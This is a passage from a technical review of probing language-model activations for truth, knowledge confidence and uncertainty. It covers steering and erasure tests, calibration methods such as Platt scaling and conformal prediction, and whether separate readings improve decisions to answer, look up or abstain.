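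Cho and colleagues' grading method is also a concern. They counted an answer as right if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. In a separate check on 300 answers, the grades from this method often differed from a language model's. TruthfulQA also accepts non-committal replies to some questions, so steering could lower the error rate by making the model more cautious, which would be an effect on uncertainty rather than truth.

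For erasure, Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction from the activations of five models, and the probes' AUROCs fell from between 0.77 and 0.94 to about 0.5. They accurately call the direction "necessary" for detection, but the result doesn't show whether the models need it. Erasure can always make the average activations of the true and false groups equal, and a linear probe then can't do better than guessing. This is so even for information that the model never uses. Testing whether the model relies on the direction requires running it on the altered activations and checking whether its answers change. Tiwari and colleagues note that earlier work did this and found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the property matters for the model's task.

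Cho and colleagues used interchange to estimate how many causal dimensions correctness has. They searched subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions for one where swapping the coordinates of a right and a wrong answer would flip the verdict. The best size was between one and five dimensions in all five models, so they conclude that correctness has at most five.

However, they did the swapping on stored activations and used a classifier to judge the result. They did not run the models on the swapped activations, so "causal" here refers to what changes the classifier's prediction. The differences between sizes were also tiny. In Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.909 with one dimension, 0.916 with three and 0.894 with 32, and the best size did not beat a single dimension by more than 0.011 in any model. Of the three experiments, only steering provides evidence about the models' behaviour.

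### Specific directions and a general one

Ying and colleagues compared truth directions of different generality. They trained a probe on all their domains together, removed its direction, and repeated this several times to collect general directions. After removing those, they trained on one domain at a time to find directions specific to it. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and measured

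log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The wrong answer was always of the same type as the correct one, such as another person's name, so this is a stricter control than random tokens.

On average, the domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05, which increased the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. Both effects were small and rarely changed which answer was more likely. They were close to zero on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer, and largest where it already strongly favoured the right one. The specific directions that worked did so mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong one more.

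Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. The choice of test may also explain the result, because SimpleQA contains only factual questions, while the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. To separate these explanations, one could steer the model on the sycophancy questions and see whether the factual directions fail there.

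### Cones of truth directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched directly for directions that change a model's answers. They showed five Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models simple statements and asked for "Yes" or "No". An optimiser then looked for perpendicular vectors that met three conditions:

- Adding the vector to a false statement's activations makes the model answer "Yes".
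- Removing it from a true statement's activations makes the model answer "No".
- Removing it barely changes the model's replies to unrelated instructions.

A cone is the set of all sums of such vectors with non-negative weights. The researchers sampled 64 random combinations from each cone to test the whole cone and not only its axes. The table shows how often removing a direction changed the answer to a true statement.

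| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the larger models have truth cones with at least five dimensions. But a direction for agreement would also meet all three conditions, since adding it produces "Yes" and removing it produces "No". The check on unrelated instructions wouldn't detect this, because those instructions rarely ask for agreement. The steered models sometimes answered in other languages, so the vectors don't just promote one English word, but they could still promote the idea of "yes". Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish the two, because adding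 a truth direction should produce "No", while adding an agreement direction should still produce "Yes".

In Gemma 2 9B, the first axis of each cone overlaps with the difference of means, with cosines from 0.12 to 0.23, while the cosines for the other axes are around 10⁻⁹. These values are far closer to zero than random directions would give, so they must come from how the search built the axes. The paper instead takes the lack of overlap as a sign that the other axes encode additional structure.

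The researchers guess that the axes might represent certainty, modality (what is possible or necessary) or particular subjects, but they couldn't label them. Even with labels, a cone would be the wrong structure for a probe with several outputs, because all its directions have the same effect on the same answer and separate outputs need directions with different effects.

### A steering test for several outputs

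If truth and uncertainty are separate in a model, steering one should change the behaviour that depends on it without changing the behaviour that depends on the other. Experimenters need to choose their measurements carefully, because a change in the model's verdict can look like a change in its certainty.

Let p be the probability that a model calls a statement true, and suppose the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are +2 for each true statement and −2 for each false one, with equal numbers of both. The average is 0, so the model has no overall leaning. The average distance from zero, which measures how firm the verdicts are, is 2. Steering towards "true" might add 1 to every value, giving +3 and −1. The average rises to 1, but the average distance from zero is still (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Steering towards "uncertain" might instead halve the original values to +1 and −1, which keeps the average at 0 but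 reduces the average distance from zero to 1.

| Steering | Average log-odds (0 before) | Average distance from zero (2 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "true" | Rises to 1 | Stays at 2 |
| Towards "uncertain" | Stays at 0 | Falls to 1 |

The test needs false statements because, on true ones alone, steering towards "true" would move the log-odds from 2 to 3 and look like an increase in certainty.

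Published studies mostly cover the two cells where a change is expected. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, Cho and colleagues, Ying and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues steered truth or correctness and measured the answers. For uncertainty, the nearest equivalents are Miao and Ungar's steering of stated confidence in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* and Kumaran's steering of abstention. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that suppressing 20 features cut a model's rate of correct replies from 99% to 0% on prompts that called for a word expressing possibility, because the model used confident wording instead. Suppressing random features had no such effect.

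These studies report almost no results for the outputs that steering should leave unchanged. None of the four truth studies measured whether steering also changed the model's stated confidence or its willingness to answer. Miao and Ungar steered the model under a prompt that told it not to solve the problem, so its accuracy could not change. In Kumaran's experiment, the model had already given its answer, so steering could not change it.

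Patel and colleagues came closest to filling a whole row by measuring both accuracy and entropy when they suppressed uncertainty features. But they had screened out the features that lowered accuracy, and they suppressed individual features instead of steering along a probe's direction, so the result doesn't directly test a probe's output.

Showing that a cell is empty also takes more data than it might seem. With 617 questions, as in Cho and colleagues' experiment, the margin of error on a difference in error rates is about 5.5 points either way. The experiment could easily miss a side effect of 4 points, which is nearly half the size of its main effect. A study should therefore decide beforehand how large a side effect it will tolerate and use enough questions to rule out anything larger. It should also steer each direction strongly enough to clearly change the behaviour that direction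 is meant to control, since a direction that has no effect at all will also show no side effects.

Knowledge confidence would add a third row and column. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only with the is-true direction, so nobody has tested whether their is-neither direction makes a model decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues' direction for unknown names increased refusals. It also reduced attention to the name, so it would probably worsen answers about familiar people too. The knowledge and truth readings would then fail the test, even though a model could plausibly act on missing knowledge by reducing recall.

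## Calibrating the scores and reporting them together

A score of 0.8 is a probability only if about 80% of the statements that receive it are true, and training a probe doesn't guarantee this. A support vector machine returns a distance from the boundary between two classes. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, a sigmoid maps that distance into the range from 0 to 1 without making it a probability. Logistic regression is trained to output probabilities, but with 800 training statements and 4,096 entries per activation, it can separate the training data almost perfectly, so its scores on new statements tend to be too extreme.

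### Platt scaling

The usual fix is to compare the scores with the labels of statements the probe did not train on. Platt scaling takes the probe's total, s = w·h + b, and fits two constants on those statements:

p = sigmoid(a·s + c)

Suppose a statement has a total of 4, which the plain sigmoid turns into 0.98. If the fit gives a = 0.3 and c = 0, the corrected probability is sigmoid(1.2) = 0.77. Temperature scaling, another common method, is the special case where c = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. With a positive a, neither method changes the order of the statements, so AUROC stays the same.

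*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* measured how much calibration helps truth probes on medical questions, using four models and four writing styles. Platt scaling lowered the average expected calibration error from 0.341 for the raw scores to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases instead of a smooth curve, lowered it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set.

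According to the paper, calibration error stayed above 0.05, a common limit for good calibration, in 15 of the 16 combinations. But each test set had only about 100 statements. Even a perfectly calibrated score, spread evenly over ten groups of ten statements, would have an error of about 0.1 by chance. Much of the remaining error of 0.135 may therefore be noise, and a test this small can't show whether a probe meets the limit.

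The correction also depends on the mix of statements. Half of the medical statements were true. If a probe calibrated on such a set gives a score of 0.8 in a setting where only 10% of statements are true, the odds of 4 to 1 shrink by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, and the score means a probability of 0.31. Refitting c can correct this, but no rescaling would recover the ranking accuracy that the medical probes lost on two other question collections, where their AUROC fell by 0.12 and 0.21.

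### Sets of possible verdicts

Conformal prediction returns a set of verdicts instead of a probability. It starts from a nonconformity score, which is high when a label fits a statement badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Here are invented scores for nine calibration statements, in order:

0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.48, 0.65, 0.81

The cutoff for including the correct verdict at least 80% of the time is the score at rank 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up if necessary, where n is the number of statements. Here the rank is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. The set for a new statement then contains every verdict with a nonconformity score of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 0.35.

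| Probabilities (true, false, neither) | Set at 80% | Set at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 | True | True |
| 0.46, 0.44, 0.10 | True, false | True, false |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | Empty | True, false, neither |

For 90% coverage, the rank is 9 and the cut-off drops to a probability of 0.19. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who add this step to sAwMIL, treat a set with one verdict as confident, a set with several as uncertain, and an empty set as a sign that the statement is too unusual to classify. Empty sets may need caution, because the statement in the last row goes from no verdicts to all three when the user asks for more coverage.

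If the new statement comes from the same source as the nine calibration statements, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It is therefore among the lowest eight with a probability of 8/10, and in that case the set includes the correct verdict. Even a useless probe would satisfy this guarantee, usually by returning large sets.

The guarantee holds only if new data resemble the calibration data. If the "neither" statements used for calibration all contain invented names, the guarantee doesn't extend to real but obscure towns. It also holds only on average. If 20% of statements get all three verdicts, which always include the correct one, then 80% coverage overall requires only 75% of the other sets to contain the correct verdict. A user who acts only on sets with a single verdict would want to know how often those are right. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for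 Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that can decline to answer. The chance that an answer is right when the model gives one is more useful than the joint chance that the model answers and is wrong, which a model can keep low by rarely answering.

### Why low calibration error is not enough

Suppose 28% of a model's answers are right. A score that is always 0.28 has no calibration error at all, but it can't tell any right answer from a wrong one. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we group answers with the same p, it splits into three parts:

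Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's probability and its share of right answers. Lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of right answers and the overall share. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of right answers. It is the same for every score on a given set of answers, and has nothing to do with the model's own uncertainty.

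Ghosh and colleagues computed this for three signals on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered 28.15% correctly. The last row of the table shows the value calculated for a constant score.

| Signal | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
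| Always 0.2815 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three signals, but its resolution was only half that of sample agreement. After calibration, stated confidence never rose above 0.5 in nine of the ten model-dataset combinations. Sample agreement was the worst calibrated but had the best Brier score, though it takes about ten times as much computation.

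The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, which was trained on semantic entropy rather than correctness. Each signal was also calibrated separately in each combination, so differences in difficulty between combinations count towards resolution. The figures therefore overstate how well each signal sorts the answers to a single set of questions.

Pooling can also hide calibration errors. If a model gets 90% right on one dataset and 10% on another of the same size, a constant score of 0.5 looks perfectly calibrated overall but is off by 40 points on each dataset. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a milder case when they used confidence scores to choose between a person's answer and a model's. Rescaling the scores lowered the pooled calibration error, but the error within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Always choosing the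 right source would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78.0%. But across 260 configurations, the best rule for each, picked in hindsight, still averaged 0.3 points less accurate than using the better source alone.

### A report on four statements

Once a three-way probe gives calibrated probabilities for true, false and neither, two of the readings follow directly. Knowledge confidence can be 1 − p(neither), and truth can be p(true) / (p(true) + p(false)). Under this definition, a disputed statement has high knowledge confidence because the model holds plenty of evidence about it. Uncertainty can be the entropy of the model's replies when someone asks it ten times whether the statement is true, with a maximum of 0.69 nats. These readings are invented:

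| Statement | Truth | Knowledge confidence | Uncertainty (nats) | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Denver is in the United States. | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0 | Accept |
| The city of Denver is in Vietnam. | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0 | Correct |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.67 | Look up |
| Pluto is a planet. | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.69 | Abstain |

The advice for the last two statements differs because it depends on what a look-up would achieve. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing whether to answer, consult a better source or abstain. It splits a model's expected loss into an irreducible part, which remains even after consulting the better source, and a reducible part. The loss from answering is the sum of both parts, the loss from consulting the source is the irreducible part plus a penalty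 for consulting it, and the loss from abstaining is a fixed penalty. The system should choose the option with the lowest loss.

Suppose the loss is the probability of giving a wrong verdict, the fee is 0.1 and the penalty for abstaining is 0.3. A guess about either statement is wrong half the time, so the loss is 0.5. Checking an atlas would almost settle the question about Staakess, reducing the loss to 0.05. For Pluto, suppose the available sources disagree nearly as much as the model's training text does, so checking them would reduce the loss only to 0.4.

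| Statement | Answer | Look up | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staakess | 0.50 | 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pluto | 0.50 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.50 | 0.30 |

With both readings, the total loss is 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. A single truth score gives the two statements 0.50 and 0.52, so in practice both get the same action. Looking up both would give a loss of 0.65, and abstaining on both would give 0.60. The single score works as well as the full report on the two Denver statements. It would do much worse on Staakess if it were confidently wrong, as two-way probes often are on invented names.

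The extra readings don't help if the system can only show or hide a statement. It would hide both the Staakess and Pluto statements, just as it would with a single score. Even in the table above, the uncertainty column doesn't affect any of the four actions. Uncertainty is more useful for deciding how to fix a model's own answer. If the answer is probably wrong and the samples disagree, another attempt may succeed, but if ten samples give the same wrong answer, the model probably needs an outside source. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, with a clarifying question for an ambiguous prompt, retrieval for a gap in knowledge, and different sampling settings for randomness in the output.

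Knowledge confidence is as hard to calibrate as it is to label, and the thresholds affect each other. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a system that first decides whether to answer directly and then whether to trust a look-up should calibrate both thresholds together, because only questions rejected at the first step reach the second.

### Testing whether the extra outputs help

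Separate readings should lead to better decisions than a single correctness score does. To test this, a researcher would set a fixed penalty for each action, give both systems the same three actions, tune their cut-offs on one set of questions, and compare their average penalties on another. The single score should have two cut-offs, so that its range is also divided among the three actions.

Both probes should also get the same labeling effort. If the three-way probe uses 500 truth labels and 500 knowledge labels, the correctness probe should get 1,000 labels, or fewer if some of the three-way probe's labels took little effort to make, as labels for invented statements do. Otherwise the extra outputs may look useful only because the three-way probe had more data.

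Peale and colleagues' experiments show why separate scores should be compared with a calibrated single score. On synthetic data, separating the two kinds of loss clearly improved decisions about when to consult a better source. On three real datasets of images and sentence pairs, most of the advantage over total uncertainty disappeared once the model was calibrated. Total and irreducible loss rose and fell together, so one number carried nearly all the information. Their system lowered penalties on one dataset by choosing among answering, consulting and abstaining, but they compared it with systems that had only two of those options, so the gain may come from the third option rather than the second score.

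*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) reports the closest test on language models. It separates the chance that an answer is right from whether the question can be answered at all. The second reading is related to knowledge confidence but also covers questions with false premises. A policy for deciding when to answer could let through at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a policy with a separate threshold for each reading kept 75% of the correct answers, while one with a single threshold on answer confidence kept 31%.

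This is a large improvement, and it came from adding the second signal. Merging the two signals into one score did better still, at 81%, which is six points higher than reporting them separately. Separate reporting does let a user see which kind of failure each threshold controls. The answerability reading also required a probe with its own training labels, while answer confidence came straight from the model's output.

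Wagner also checked whether the answerability probes could be relying on the wording of the questions. On the main dataset, the probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words of the question reached 0.87. On real user questions, some with false premises, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the word-only classifier 0.59. The probes were still useful at these lower scores. When Wagner told a model to check every premise, it challenged sound and false ones alike. Using the probe to decide when to give that instruction tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

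Other studies also find that adding a second signal improves the score. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) added a correctness probe to entropy measures and detected wrong answers better on all three datasets. The combination usually beat the probe alone as well, though it didn't reliably improve calibration on the hardest dataset. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicted whether at least one of six sampled answers would be right, which determines whether another attempt is worthwhile. For Qwen, a probe and the entropy of the first token each had an AUROC of about 0.88, and combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07 over entropy alone.

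Neither result requires showing a user two numbers. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents its scores as a guide to choosing a fix, not as a replacement for an overall score that predicts failure. A study that measures only failure prediction can therefore miss the main benefit of separate readings.

### Long reasoning

The choice of fix matters most when a model has spent thousands of tokens on a problem. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted wrong attempts at hard mathematics problems into three kinds. They restarted the model from many points in each attempt and counted how often it still reached the right answer. A probe trained on final answers then scored each attempt, and they counted a wrong attempt as missed if its score was at least 0.5. These are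 the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3:

| Kind of failure | A sensible response | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeds, even from the start | Use a stronger model or abstain | 79–83% |
| One step ruins an attempt that could have succeeded | Go back to before that step | 81% |
| The attempt could still have succeeded at every point checked | Try again | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used only features of the text. A well-calibrated probe can still score failures above the cut-off, because most attempts were right. For example, if 30% of the attempts with a score of 0.7 are wrong, that score is perfectly calibrated, but all of those failures are above the cut-off.

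A low correctness score doesn't show how to respond either. The probe usually gave higher scores to attempts that a single step had ruined than to attempts that could still have succeeded (AUROC 0.76). A second probe, which read the same layers but was trained on how often restarts succeeded, tended to rank them the other way round (AUROC 0.40). The probes also differed in design, so their training labels may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, anyone who wants to use a probe's score to decide how to respond should train and test the probe for that purpose.

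A classifier could partly separate problems the model could almost never solve from those where one step ruined the attempt. Its AUROC was 0.055 higher than that of the best method that didn't use activations. The researchers had decided beforehand to count only gains of at least 0.05, and the gain on the 4-billion-parameter model was just short of that, at 0.049. Finding the step that ruined an attempt was harder. In 10 runs on the smaller model, a probe trained to find it never beat a rule that guessed the step from the attempt's length alone.

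Choosing an intervention may not require a model's activations. In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) used three features of how a model's failed attempts were distributed to predict which intervention could get the model to solve a problem. A probe would justify the labels needed to train it only if it predicted better than such features, or equally well from fewer attempts.

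### Passing uncertainty between agents

When several models work in a chain, information about the first model's uncertainty can be lost before the second one acts. A search query looks the same whether the first model was confident in it or nearly chose another. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that attaching one confidence score is not enough, because the score doesn't indicate whether the next model should clarify the request, retrieve more evidence or try again. They propose passing on information from the first model's activations.

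In one experiment, Qwen-1.5B answered questions that require combining several facts. The researchers labelled its uncertainty using semantic entropy, then compared how well they could recover that label from different messages. Information from activations worked better than the answer alone, a confidence score or a verbal description of the uncertainty.

The result supports using activations, but it doesn't show that one number is too few. The label measures only the amount of uncertainty, so a single number could convey it perfectly. Testing whether one number is too few would require giving the second model several possible actions and counting how often each kind of message leads it to the right one. The paper suggests measures for this, such as how often retries succeed and how often the second model accepts a bad result.
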